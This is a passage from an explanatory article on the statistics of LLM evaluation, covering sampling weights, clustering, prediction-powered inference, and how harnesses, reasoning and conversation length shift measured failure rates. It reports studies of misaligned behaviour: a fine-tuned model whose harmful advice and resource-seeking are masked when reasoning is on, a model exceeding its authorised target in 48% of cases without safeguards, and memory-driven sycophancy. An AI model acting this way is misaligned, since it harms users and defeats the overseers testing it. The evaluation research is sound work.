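When oversampling makes an estimate less precise, large weights are usually the reason. In the "nearly all long" design, one failed short chat would add 0.16 points to the estimate, over a third of the true total. Pinterest's dashboards therefore show an effective sample size, $(\sum_i a_i)^2 / \sum_i a_i^2$, where $a_i$ is the weight of sampled item $i$. This formula can understate precision. It gives about 7,400 for the Neyman design's 10,000 labels, although they estimate the failure rate as precisely as about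 17,000 random labels would. The lower figure is appropriate for questions unrelated to risk, such as how many users write in French.

### When the sample contains no failures

The "nearly all long" design can also understate uncertainty, because its 500 short chats have a 61% chance of containing no failures. If they contain none, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero for 80% of the traffic, even though the sample doesn't prove that short chats never fail.

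The rule of three gives a better answer. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent random draws is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the data:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 500 short chats, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.6%. Since short chats make up 80% of use, they could contribute up to 0.48 percentage points to the overall rate, more than the true total for all three kinds of use. To show that short chats fail less than once in 10,000, an evaluator needs 30,000 of them without a failure. Showing that failures are even rarer requires either more conversations or extrapolation, which adds its own assumptions.

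The rule of three applies only to cases drawn at random from the population being studied. If a model passes 3,000 tests that its developer wrote, the result doesn't show that its failure rate in real use is at most 0.1%.

### Samples that come in groups

So far we have treated each label as a separate piece of information, but evaluators often sample in clusters, such as several conversations from one user or several questions about one passage. If a model handles one of a user's conversations badly, it will probably handle that user's similar conversations badly too, so the second failure adds less information than the first.

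The design effect is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance. For clusters of equal size it is

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of units in each cluster and $\rho$ is the correlation between outcomes within a cluster. Suppose an evaluator picks 1,000 users at random and takes 10 conversations from each. With a correlation of 0.05 the design effect is 1.45, and the 10,000 conversations are worth about 6,900 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3 it is 3.7, and they are worth about 2,700.

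Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks, with and without allowing for clusters. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage, and MGSM translates the same maths problems into several languages. The last two columns of the table apply the design-effect formula to Miller's figures, treating all clusters as the same size.

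| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Standard error, clustered ÷ naive | Equivalent independent questions | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 | 0.54 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 | 0.28 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,890 | 0.09 |

DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H but carries much less information by this measure. Someone who ignored the clusters would report a margin of error a third as wide as it should be.

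Whether clusters matter depends on the target population. An evaluator who samples individual PRISM responses at random to estimate the average rating of all 68,371 doesn't need to adjust for clusters, because the target is fixed and each response has the same chance of selection. The evaluator has to treat the 1,500 participants as the sample to draw any conclusions about people who didn't take part.

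Even standard errors adjusted for clustering are unreliable when there are few clusters. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points should not rely on the central limit theorem, which justifies the usual interval of plus or minus two standard errors. For clustered questions, it proposes a Bayesian model in which each cluster has its own success rate.

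### New prompts and repeated answers

Since a model's answers to the same prompt vary, an evaluator has to choose between testing more prompts and running each prompt several times. Let $B$ be the variance between prompts in their probability of failure, and let $V$ be the average variance between repeated answers to the same prompt. With $n$ random prompts and $K$ runs of each, the variance of the estimated failure rate is

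$$\frac{1}{n}\left(B + \frac{V}{K}\right)$$

Repeating prompts shrinks only the second term. Suppose every long personal conversation with the invented assistant has the same 4% chance of failure. Then $B$ is zero, and running one conversation a thousand times is as informative as running a thousand different ones. If instead 4% of the conversations always fail and the rest never do, $V$ is zero, and running a conversation again adds nothing. A test with one run per conversation can't distinguish these cases, but the difference matters to users because trying again after a bad reply can help only in the first case.

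Miller gives an example between the extremes, in which the prompts' success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Two runs per prompt reduce the variance by a third and four runs halve it, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds. For a fixed total number of runs, using a new random prompt each time is always at least as precise as repeating prompts. Repeats make sense mainly when prompts are scarce or expensive to prepare, as with a benchmark of 100 difficult programming tasks.

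Sida Wang's *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models, with both models in each pair answering the same questions. Variation between repeated answers to the same question usually added more noise to the difference between the two models than the choice of questions did. On a 500-question maths benchmark, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from repeated answers. Averaging several answers to each question therefore helps a lot in paired comparisons, where much of the difficulty of each question cancels out. It may help less when estimating a single model's failure rate, because question difficulty doesn't cancel out there.

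The safe method is to average the answers to each prompt first and calculate the standard error from those averages. Some evaluators instead run the same prompts five times and report the spread of the five scores as their margin of error, which measures $V$ but leaves out $B$. Others pool all the answers and treat them as independent, which is also wrong because the answers to each prompt form a cluster.

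Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, isn't a good substitute for averaging repeated answers. In one of Miller's examples, it removes the variance between answers to the same question but triples the variance between questions, because a question the model gets right 60% of the time becomes one it always gets right.

### Combining a cheap judge with human labels

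An AI judge can label a million conversations for less than it costs people to read a few thousand. The judge's mistakes don't average out, however many conversations it labels. In prediction-powered inference (PPI), the evaluator has the judge label everything and has people label a random sample, and uses the sample to correct the judge's average:

$$\hat\theta_{PPI} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in S}(y_i - f_i)$$

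Here $f_i$ is the judge's label for conversation $i$, $y_i$ is the human label, $N$ is the number of conversations the judge labels, and $n$ is the number that people label. If the judge's labels overstate the failure rate by half a percentage point, the second term subtracts about half a point. The estimate is therefore unbiased even if the judge is poor, as long as the human labels are right and the sample is random.

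Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that this formula is identical to the difference estimator that survey statisticians have used since the 1970s. In surveys, $f_i$ would usually be a prediction from census or administrative records. PPI++, a later refinement, multiplies the judge's contribution by a tuning factor $\lambda$ and has the same form as another old survey method, the generalized regression estimator. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) draws the same parallels and notes that the newer literature also covers quantities such as regression coefficients, while survey statisticians mostly studied means and totals.

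The variance of the PPI estimate depends on the judge's errors, $y_i - f_i$, rather than on the outcomes themselves. When failures are rare, even an accurate judge can make too many errors to help. The earlier judge, which misses no failures but flags one good response in 200, is right 99.5% of the time. Yet with 10,000 random human labels, plain PPI with this judge raises the standard error from 0.065 points to 0.070, because the correction term has to estimate the number of false flags, which outnumber the real failures. With the best tuning factor, about 0.46, the standard error falls to 0.048.

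Kawano, Li and Parker found the same problem in real data. Plain PPI that used a weaker model's answers as predictions did worse than the random sample alone.

An evaluator can also use the judge's flags to decide which conversations people should check. In a million conversations, this judge would flag about 9,300, of which about 4,300 would be real failures. Suppose people check a random 2,000 of the flagged conversations and a random 8,000 of the others. The flagged part of the estimate has a standard error of only 0.01 percentage points. People would find no failures among the 8,000 unflagged conversations, so by the rule of three the judge misses failures in at most about 0.04% of all conversations. This is far more precise than a simple random sample of 10,000. Checking every flagged conversation would be a mistake, because it would leave only about 700 labels for the rest and raise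 the upper limit on missed failures to about 0.4%, as large as the failure rate itself.

Another approach is to estimate the judge's error rates separately and correct the reported rate with a formula. Dobi and colleagues give it as

$$\theta = \frac{\theta_J - f}{r - f}$$

where $\theta_J$ is the rate the judge reports, $r$ is the share of real violations it catches, and $f$ is the share of acceptable items it wrongly flags. For the invented assistant, a reported 0.93% with $r = 1$ and $f = 0.5\%$ corrects to 0.43%. But if the evaluator estimates $f$ from 2,000 good responses, that estimate alone has a standard error of 0.16 points, which passes almost entirely into the result. Pinterest treats the correction as optional and prefers to monitor the judge's error rates over time. Dobi and colleagues also say that in many policy areas, inconsistent labelling and changes in topic cause more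 day-to-day variation than sampling does.

These corrections don't automatically carry over to comparisons between groups. Mozer considers an evaluator who calculates one correction from all the human labels and applies it to two groups. If the judge overstates failures by 0.5 points for English speakers and 0.2 points for Spanish speakers, the correction cancels when the evaluator subtracts one rate from the other, leaving a false gap of 0.3 points. Adding human labels won't remove this gap if the evaluator still applies the same correction to both groups. Each group needs its own correction, and enough human labels to calculate it.

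### Estimates for small groups

Estimating a failure rate for each kind of task quickly becomes expensive because it takes so many human labels. If an evaluator spreads 10,000 labels evenly over 100 kinds of task, each kind gets 100. With a failure rate of 0.43%, about two thirds of the kinds would show no failures at all. Survey statisticians face the same problem when a national survey reaches only a few dozen people in a county. They use small area estimation, which combines a county's own data with data from other counties.

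The standard model, which Fay and Herriot published in 1979, takes a weighted average of two numbers for each group. One is the direct estimate from the group's own labels. The other is a prediction from a regression across all groups. The direct estimate gets weight

$$\gamma_i = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + d_i}$$

where $d_i$ is the sampling variance of the direct estimate and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the groups' true rates around the regression. If a group's direct estimate has a standard error of 10 points and groups typically differ from the regression by 10 points, the two numbers get equal weight. With many more labels, $d_i$ shrinks and the group's own data take over.

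Kawano, Li and Parker combine this smoothing with PPI by calculating a tuned PPI estimate for each group and then smoothing the estimates across groups. A second version also uses a hierarchy, so that the estimate for a type of algebra problem draws more on other maths tasks than on reading tasks.

They tested the methods on two fully labelled datasets, so they could calculate the true rates. The first contains 9,324 questions of 34 types from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public benchmark collection. They used a random 10% of the questions, or about 27 per type, to estimate how accurately phi-4, a Microsoft model, answers each type. As predictions they used either the answers of an earlier model specialised in maths or each question's historical difficulty, meaning the share of earlier models that answered it correctly. The table gives the typical error per question type, in percentage points,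 averaged over 100 random samples.

| Method | With the maths model's answers | With historical difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample alone | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| PPI | 10.6 | 7.4 |
| Tuned PPI | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| Tuned PPI with smoothing | 7.5 | 6.1 |
| Tuned PPI with smoothing and hierarchy | 7.2 | 5.9 |

Smoothing without any predictions barely helped, leaving an error of about 8.0. Most of the gain came from prior information about each type, such as its average historical difficulty.

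The second study treated PRISM as the traffic of one service that passes conversations to 21 models. It used 10% of the ratings to estimate average user satisfaction in 63 groups, one for each combination of model and conversation type. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, predicted every rating for about six dollars in total. Its predictions correlated only 0.40 with individual ratings but 0.93 with the group averages, so they were much more useful for smoothing than for correcting single responses. Tuned PPI, smoothing and some facts about each response together reduced the typical error from 2.5 points to 1.5 on the 100-point scale. In the quarter of groups with the least precise estimates, the average width of the 95% intervals fell from 15 points to 7.

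Part of that gain may not transfer to other products. One of the added facts was whether the participant had chosen the response over its alternatives, and participants rated the responses they chose much higher. Most assistants show only one response at a time, so their logs contain no comparable data. With the judge alone, smoothing reduced the error to 2.3 points, or to 1.9 with the hierarchy.

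Neither study involves rare failures. Smoothing also pulls unusual groups towards the rest, most strongly when they have few labels. That lowers the average error, but a safety evaluator may care most about the one small group in which the model behaves much worse than expected. Reporting the direct estimate next to the smoothed one would be sensible for such a group.

### When the chances of selection are unknown

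Plenty of evaluation data come from complaints, volunteers or automatic flags, with no known selection probabilities. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the error of a simple average from any sample, random or not:

$$\bar y_{\text{sample}} - \bar y_{\text{population}} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

In this formula, $f$ is the fraction of the population in the sample, and $\sigma$ is the outcome's standard deviation in the population. The correlation $\rho$ is between the outcome and an indicator that equals 1 for units in the sample and 0 for all others. It measures how strongly selection favours high or low outcomes. The formula is an algebraic identity, so it holds for every dataset whose recorded values are correct.

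A simple random sample from $N$ units typically has a $\rho$ of about $1/\sqrt{N}$ in size, which is tiny for a large population. Other ways of selecting have no such guarantee. Equating the expected error with that of a random sample gives the number of random observations that the data are worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{f}{1-f} \times \frac{1}{\rho^2}$$

Meng applied this to surveys before the 2016 US presidential election, in which Trump supporters were slightly less likely to report their preference. He estimated a correlation of about −0.005. At that level, reports from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, are about as accurate as a random sample of 400. As with the *Literary Digest* poll, the usual margin of error would not reflect this bias.

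Kawano, Li and Parker ran an experiment of this kind on PRISM. They drew samples in which responses that participants had chosen were only 0.54 times as likely to appear as responses they had rejected, and then estimated satisfaction as if the samples were random. Chosen responses had an average rating of 81.7 and the others 54.1, so the estimates came out too low. With 5% of the responses, the correlation between being in the sample and the rating was 0.029 in size. Meng's formula then gives

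$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{0.05}{0.95} \times \frac{1}{0.029^2} \approx 63$$

About 3,400 labels therefore carry as much information about overall satisfaction as 63 random ones. Doubling the number of labels with the same preference for rejected responses would leave this figure at about 63, because the bias would stay the same. The margin of error would shrink, but around the wrong value. In the experiment, the bias persisted as the samples grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time.

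PPI didn't fix the bias, because its correction comes from the labelled responses, which are the biased part of the data. The judge, GPT-5 nano, scored chosen and rejected responses only about 5 points apart, while the participants' ratings differed by about 28. Its errors therefore depended on whether a response was chosen, and that choice also drove the selection.

If an evaluator knew that rejected responses were sampled at nearly twice the rate of chosen ones, the Horvitz-Thompson estimator could remove the bias by dividing by the sampling probabilities, as it does for Pinterest's risky posts. Someone who gets a folder of user complaints doesn't know those probabilities, and can't estimate $\rho$ from the folder either, since it contains no unselected conversations to compare with. Meng suggests borrowing a plausible range for $\rho$ from similar studies where the true answer later became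 known, as it does after an election. For an AI system, a small random sample of the same traffic would provide that range, and a few hundred labeled conversations chosen at random may well be more informative than the whole folder.

### Curated and random subsets of benchmarks

Developers who want to save money on a large benchmark often run only part of it. Some methods use the results of earlier models to pick a small set of especially informative questions, then predict the full score from the new model's answers. If the new model gets the same kinds of questions right as earlier models did, a hundred questions chosen this way can give a better estimate of the full score than a hundred chosen at random.

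Kawano, Li and Parker cite a 2025 study by Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, which found that none of these methods consistently beat the average of a random subset once the new model was more accurate than the models used to build the predictor. This is a problem, since people usually want to test a model because it is better than its predecessors. Kawano, Li and Parker also cite a 2026 study by Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, which found that consistently ranking two models of similar accuracy in the right order requires a subset so large that random selection is competitive.

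A curated subset still makes sense for quick checks during development, when a wrong result does little harm and the models change only slightly between tests. For a published score, a random subset has the advantage that its margin of error doesn't depend on the new model resembling older ones.

Evaluators can also use earlier models' results while still choosing questions at random. They can group the questions by how difficult they were for those models and sample at random within each group, or draw a random subset and use that difficulty as the prediction in tuned PPI. In the phi-4 study, tuned PPI reduced the typical error from 8.2 to 7.4 points, about the same improvement as having 23% more labels. If different questions are hard for the next model, the tuning factor shrinks towards zero and the gain disappears, but the estimate remains roughly unbiased.

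## Settings and conditions under which the model is run

Even a perfect random sample of conversations leaves the evaluator with choices to make. The same coding request can reach a model with or without step-by-step reasoning, with or without tools, and after one earlier message or forty. The target population therefore consists of pairs, each made up of an input $x$ and the conditions $c$ under which the system receives it:

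$$\theta = \sum_{x,c} p(x,c)\, q(x,c)$$

As before, $p$ is a share of use and $q$ is the probability of the behaviour, but both are now defined for each pair. If a product has only one configuration, the formula reduces to the earlier one, in which the version stood for all the settings at once.

Suppose the hypothetical assistant fails in 0.5% of coding tasks with reasoning on and 3% with it off, and 80% of coding users leave it on. That gives the 1% failure rate for coding tasks that we have used so far. With the same conversations, an evaluator who runs every coding task with reasoning on would estimate an overall failure rate of 0.36%, and one who turns it off would estimate 0.73%. Drawing the settings at random wouldn't necessarily help either, because people choose settings to suit the task, so $p(x,c)$ is usually not the input's share times the setting's share.

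### Tools and surrounding software

A model usually works inside a harness, the software that passes it information and carries out its actions. In ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games that come without instructions, the harness shows the model the state of the game and sends back its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports two main scores for the model from the same day. The model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and carries forward only whatever notes the model writes. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

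The two scores also come from different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts. ARC Prize ran all the combinations:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

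Raising reasoning effort from low to maximum adds 45 points with the Standard harness but less than one point with the Provider Adapter. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of reasoning depends on the harness and has no single value here. More reasoning can also lower the score. With the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low effort, so an evaluator who tested only no reasoning and maximum effort would have missed the drop at low effort.

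OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why the harness matters. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, therefore had to work out each game again at every move and gradually lost the record of what it had tried. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI reports only the combined effect of the two changes, not how much each contributed.

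### Reasoning and token budgets

Reasoning can also hide a change that training has made to a model. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned (trained further) a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 6,000 medical questions with answers, some subtly harmful and the rest correct. Kaplan varied the harmful share, or dose, while keeping the questions and the amount of training the same, and tested each model with reasoning on and off.

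One test used 240 new medical questions. Another, on self-interest, used 30 questions in six wordings each to check whether the model would take more resources, access or influence than its task needed. The table shows how often the models gave harmful medical advice. For the self-interest test, it shows how many percentage points lower their rate of acceptable answers was than that of the model trained only on correct advice.

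| Harmful share of training answers | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful medical advice, reasoning on | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Harmful medical advice, reasoning off | 0% | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |
| Drop on self-interest questions, reasoning on | – | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 8.7 | 12.1 |
| Drop on self-interest questions, reasoning off | – | 4.7 | 15.0 | 30.4 | 36.1 | 42.9 |

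At a dose of 75%, the model gave harmful advice in 42% of cases with reasoning off, but an evaluator who tested the same weights only with reasoning on would have found almost nothing wrong. The true rates of harmful advice are probably higher, because the AI judge recognised only 77% of known harmful answers.

The model didn't seem to be reasoning its way to a bad answer and then covering it up, since misaligned reasoning preceded an acceptable answer in under 2% of replies. Kaplan suggests two other explanations, which could both be true: the training examples, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers directly, or reasoning lets its original safety training take effect again. The experiment used small models and deliberately harmful training, so it's unclear to what extent reasoning would hide misalignment in a large commercial model.

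The token budget, which limits how much text a model can generate, can also affect results. In a separate run at the 75% dose, scores on self-interest questions dropped 20.9 points without reasoning but 4.7 points when the model could reason for up to 256 tokens (a few sentences). A product that cuts reasoning short to save money may therefore behave differently from the version its developer tested.

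Evaluators also need a rule for runs that use up the token budget. In one experiment, the model trained on harmful advice ran out of tokens at least once on 40% of the questions. Kaplan discarded those runs and asked again, up to three times. Discarding them may have hidden part of the change, because the longest deliberations looked somewhat more affected, although the evidence for that is weak.

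### Wording and language

A benchmark usually includes only one wording of each question, but users may phrase the same question in many ways. Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, had a language model reword problems from three benchmarks and a second model discard any rewording that changed the correct answer, which left about 20 rewordings per problem. Microsoft's Phi-4 solved 93.4% of grade-school maths problems in their original wording. It solved 99.2% in at least one wording, but only 38.2% in every wording. It correctly answered a problem about the thickness of four books, but when a rewording split the problem into a series of smaller questions, it replied that it had too little information.

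Phi-4's 38.2% is much lower than the accuracy a typical user would see. If each rewording independently had a 4% chance of making a correct answer wrong, 20 rewordings would make 56% of correct answers wrong at least once, close to the 59% that Phi-4 lost. The average loss per rewording is probably larger than 4%, since failures tend to fall on the same problems, but it is still far smaller than the drop from 93.4% to 38.2%. Thakur and colleagues also found that strong models lose more from rewording than they gain. This is partly because a model that gets 93% right has few wrong answers to correct.

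Scores on a benchmark's original wording may overstate a model's ability. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that most of the models it tested lost accuracy on paraphrased questions across six benchmarks. The models may have seen the original questions in training. Older benchmarks, which are more likely to be in training data, tended to show more of these losses, but the trend was not statistically significant.

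A more informative result than the best or worst case is the distribution of scores across wordings. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, introduced PromptEval, the first method for estimating this distribution cheaply across many prompt templates. A template is the fixed text and formatting around each question. PromptEval runs a small sample of template-question pairs, balanced so that each template and each question appears about equally often. In its simplest form, it then fits the model

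$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a_i - b_j)}}$$

where $a_i$ measures how helpful template $i$ is and $b_j$ how difficult question $j$ is. The fitted model predicts the results of the missing pairs, which gives an estimated score for every template. On MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, PromptEval estimated the distribution across 100 templates accurately for the price of running the benchmark twice.

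PromptEval's formula treats each template as helping or hurting all questions in a similar way, so it would miss a template that hurts performance only on long questions. It also weights every template equally. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest using the bottom 5% of the distribution to estimate performance for users who don't know how to write good prompts, but this works only if the template pool contains the kinds of prompts those users write.

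Wording also matters more when the measurement is narrower. Across 15 open models, the best and worst templates differed by around 10 points within a typical MMLU subject but by much less in the average over all subjects. Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every template. Maia Polo and colleagues found little agreement between models about which templates work best, while Thakur and colleagues found that models largely agree about which rewordings do the most damage. The first study varied templates, which mostly change the format, while the second reworded the problems themselves.

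Wording can also distort comparisons between languages. When a multiple-choice test is scored by the probability a model assigns to the exact text of each answer, an awkward translation can lower the score even if the model has the relevant knowledge. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) scored each answer option by its best paraphrase, and the gaps between English and Spanish scores shrank, so some of the apparent difference in knowledge came from phrasing. Users who write in Spanish may still get worse answers, so evaluators have to test in the languages people use rather than infer performance from English scores.

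### Length of conversation and temperature

People often reveal what they want over several messages. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split complete instructions for six kinds of task into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. The 15 models scored 39% lower on average than when they got the whole instruction at once. When they got all the pieces in a single message, they kept 95% of their original score, so dividing the instruction into pieces did little harm by itself. The models tended to guess at missing details early and then stick to their guesses.

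These models are now old, and newer ones may perform better. The simulation is also artificial, since real users don't limit what they reveal in each message so strictly. But in a smaller experiment with two models, spreading an instruction over just two messages caused the problem, so an evaluator can't avoid it by excluding only very long conversations.

Safety can also change after the first reply. *TAF-MED* (2026) tested eight models in 4,000 conversations with users who said they intended to treat themselves. The first reply was safe in 2,915 conversations, but 61.4% of those later turned unsafe. The share ranged from 24.4% for Grok 4.3 to 96.2% for the worst model. The worst model gave fewer unsafe first replies than GPT-5.4 Mini, so a test of first replies alone would have ranked it as the safer of the two, the reverse of their order in longer conversations.

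*Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) tested three models on yes-or-no questions and found that the effects of conversation length depended on the model and the kind of conversation, and were mostly neutral or beneficial. One model, Qwen2.5, became less accurate and less likely to express uncertainty as a conversation with misleading content went on. A conversation's content may therefore matter more than its length. Jain and Park (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used two weeks of real interactions from 38 people and found that giving Gemini 2.5 Pro a memory profile of the user increased overly agreeable answers by 45%, an effect that a test would miss if it started every conversation with an empty memory.

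Lowering the temperature makes a model's answers more consistent, but less so in longer conversations. Laban and Hayashi measured the gap between a model's 90th and 10th percentile scores on repeated runs of the same instruction. When GPT-4o received the complete instruction in one message, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced this gap from 17.8 points to 2.8. When the instruction was spread over several messages, the gap fell only from 41.0 to 31.8, because small differences early in a conversation lead to different replies later. An evaluator who tests single messages at temperature 0 could therefore conclude that a product is consistent when its users get very different results.

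### System prompts, filters and servers

Most outside evaluators test models through an API because it's cheap and easy to automate. Users of a chat app get the same model with a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), perhaps a safety filter, and other software. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this difference matters by running 14 conversations of 20 turns with each of two OpenAI models, both through the API and in ChatGPT. A simulated user brought up conspiracy theories, delusions or pseudoscience, and research assistants graded every reply.

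GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing delusions, through the API as in ChatGPT, and it referred the user to outside help only a fortieth as often. GPT-5 showed more harmful behaviour in ChatGPT than through the API, though the difference was smaller. No fixed correction would therefore turn API results into results for the app. The sample is small and the graders agreed only moderately, but the difference for GPT-4o is too large to ignore. The experiment can't separate the effects of the system prompt from those of the filters or the rest of the app, and it relies on OpenAI's documentation to establish that the underlying models were the same.

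A safety filter blocks or replaces some requests or replies. If the hypothetical assistant's 4% failure rate in long conversations came from a test without a filter, and the filter stops three quarters of those failures, users would see a 1% failure rate in long conversations, and the overall rate would drop from 0.43% to 0.28%. The filter would also block some harmless conversations, which a test without it can't measure. OpenAI reports in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases on a difficult test "without production safeguards". This figure is a useful warning about the model, but it doesn't estimate how often customers saw this behaviour, because they used the model with the safeguards on.

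A model's behaviour can also depend on which company serves it. Companies may run the same open model with different software, default settings or numerical precision, since lower precision makes a model cheaper to run. Kaplan's readings of one unmodified model differed by up to about 3 points between instances of a rented server, even though the company stayed the same. An evaluator should therefore record who served the model and, where possible, run both sides of a comparison on the same server.

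### Fixing, sampling or crossing the conditions

The simplest approach is to fix every condition at its deployed value. This works well for a product with one system prompt and no adjustable settings, but the result applies only to that configuration.

If users or customers can change the settings, the evaluator can sample settings in proportion to their use. The easiest way is to draw conversations from a log along with the settings they ran under, so that the sample reflects which settings are used for which tasks. Suppose a company deployed Kaplan's 75% model, which gives harmful advice on 2% of medical questions with reasoning on and 42% with it off. If 30% of the company's medical questions ran with reasoning off, the overall rate would be 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 42% = 14%. An evaluator can also oversample a rare setting and give those conversations less weight in the overall rate, as with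 rare kinds of conversation.

Sampling in proportion to use gives the overall failure rate but may not show which setting causes the failures. To find the cause, the evaluator can use a factorial design, which tests every combination of settings. ARC Prize's table, for example, crosses six levels of effort with two harnesses.

Take the hypothetical assistant's long personal conversations, which fail 4% of the time. Suppose the developer wants to know the effects of reasoning, the system prompt and a memory profile of the user. Each is either on or off, so there are eight combinations:

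| Reasoning | System prompt | Memory profile | Failure rate | In the half design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | Off | 2% | |
| Off | On | Off | 2% | Yes |
| On | Off | Off | 3% | Yes |
| Off | Off | Off | 3% | |
| On | On | On | 4% | Yes |
| Off | On | On | 10% | |
| On | Off | On | 5% | |
| Off | Off | On | 11% | Yes |

The effect of a condition is the difference between the average of the four rows where it is on and the average of the four where it is off. Turning reasoning off adds 3 points on average, removing the system prompt adds 1, and adding the memory profile adds 5. The full design also shows that turning reasoning off matters only when the model has a memory profile, in which case it adds 6 points.

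Many developers change one setting at a time instead. Starting from the first row, they would find that turning reasoning off doesn't change the failure rate, removing the system prompt raises it by 1 percentage point, and adding memory raises it by 2. They would expect a failure rate of 5% with all three changes, but the actual rate is 11%.

A fractional design tests only some of the combinations, chosen so that the settings stay balanced. The half design in the table has four rows, and each setting appears in two of them. At 1,000 conversations per row, it needs 4,000 conversations instead of 8,000, and the developer has to set up only four configurations. Its estimates of the average effects of reasoning and memory are correct, but its estimate of the effect of removing the system prompt is a gain of 4 points instead of 1.

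This happens because the half design can't separate the effect of the system prompt from the interaction between reasoning and memory, a problem statisticians call aliasing. The rows without a system prompt include the one where reasoning is off and memory is on, so removing the prompt appears to cause the failures from that combination. The other four rows would give the opposite error, suggesting that removing the prompt lowers the failure rate by 2 points. Running more conversations in the same four rows would make either estimate more precise but wouldn't correct it.

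The more settings there are, the more combinations a fractional design can skip. Ten settings with two values each have 1,024 combinations, but 32 well-chosen ones are enough to separate the effect of each setting from every interaction between two settings. Those 32 can't separate some of the interactions from one another, so a developer who expects a particular interaction, such as between reasoning and memory, needs a design that can measure it.

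Neither design directly gives the failure rate that users experience. The eight rows average 5%, but nobody uses the product without its system prompt. If 30% of long conversations have no memory profile, 60% have memory and reasoning, and 10% have memory without reasoning, the weighted rate is 0.3 × 2% + 0.6 × 4% + 0.1 × 10% = 4%.

### The bare model or the whole system

People disagree about whether an evaluation should test a model in a minimal harness or test the whole system that users get. ARC Prize uses a minimal harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and because it thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games without special help. OpenAI argues that its models learn in training to rely on their earlier reasoning and have access to it in OpenAI's products, so a harness that discards it tests them under a handicap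 that users don't face.

OpenAI has an interest in the higher scores, but its point about deployment is sound. A "bare" model still needs software to show it the game, and deleting old messages is as much a design choice as summarising them. The same harness can therefore suit one company's models better than another's. But if every company uses its own harness, a higher score could come from better software rather than a better model. Such scores are fine for a customer choosing a product, but less useful for someone studying how quickly the models themselves improve.

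ARC Prize now reports and labels both kinds of score, but people sometimes compare one kind with the other. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. Astra still leads by about 55 points on that harness, but about 37 points of the widely reported gap came from comparing different harnesses.

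Safety evaluations should test the whole system when they aim to estimate how often a product's users encounter a failure. For this reason, Kirgis and colleagues argue for testing as close to real use as possible and ask companies to offer an API that behaves like their chat apps. A test without filters or reasoning instead shows what could happen if someone removes those protections or they stop working. Kaplan recommends testing with reasoning both on and off, because operators often shorten or disable it to save time and money. Testing without protections matters especially for models with open weights, since anyone who downloads one can run it without the original developer's system prompt and filters.

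## Replaying past conversations with a new model

A developer about to release a model already has many realistic inputs from months of users' conversations with the previous model. OpenAI has the new model respond to those conversations and uses the responses to predict how often it will misbehave after release, a method the company calls deployment simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes the method and compares its predictions with traffic from real releases.

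### From old logs to a forecast

The method has five steps:

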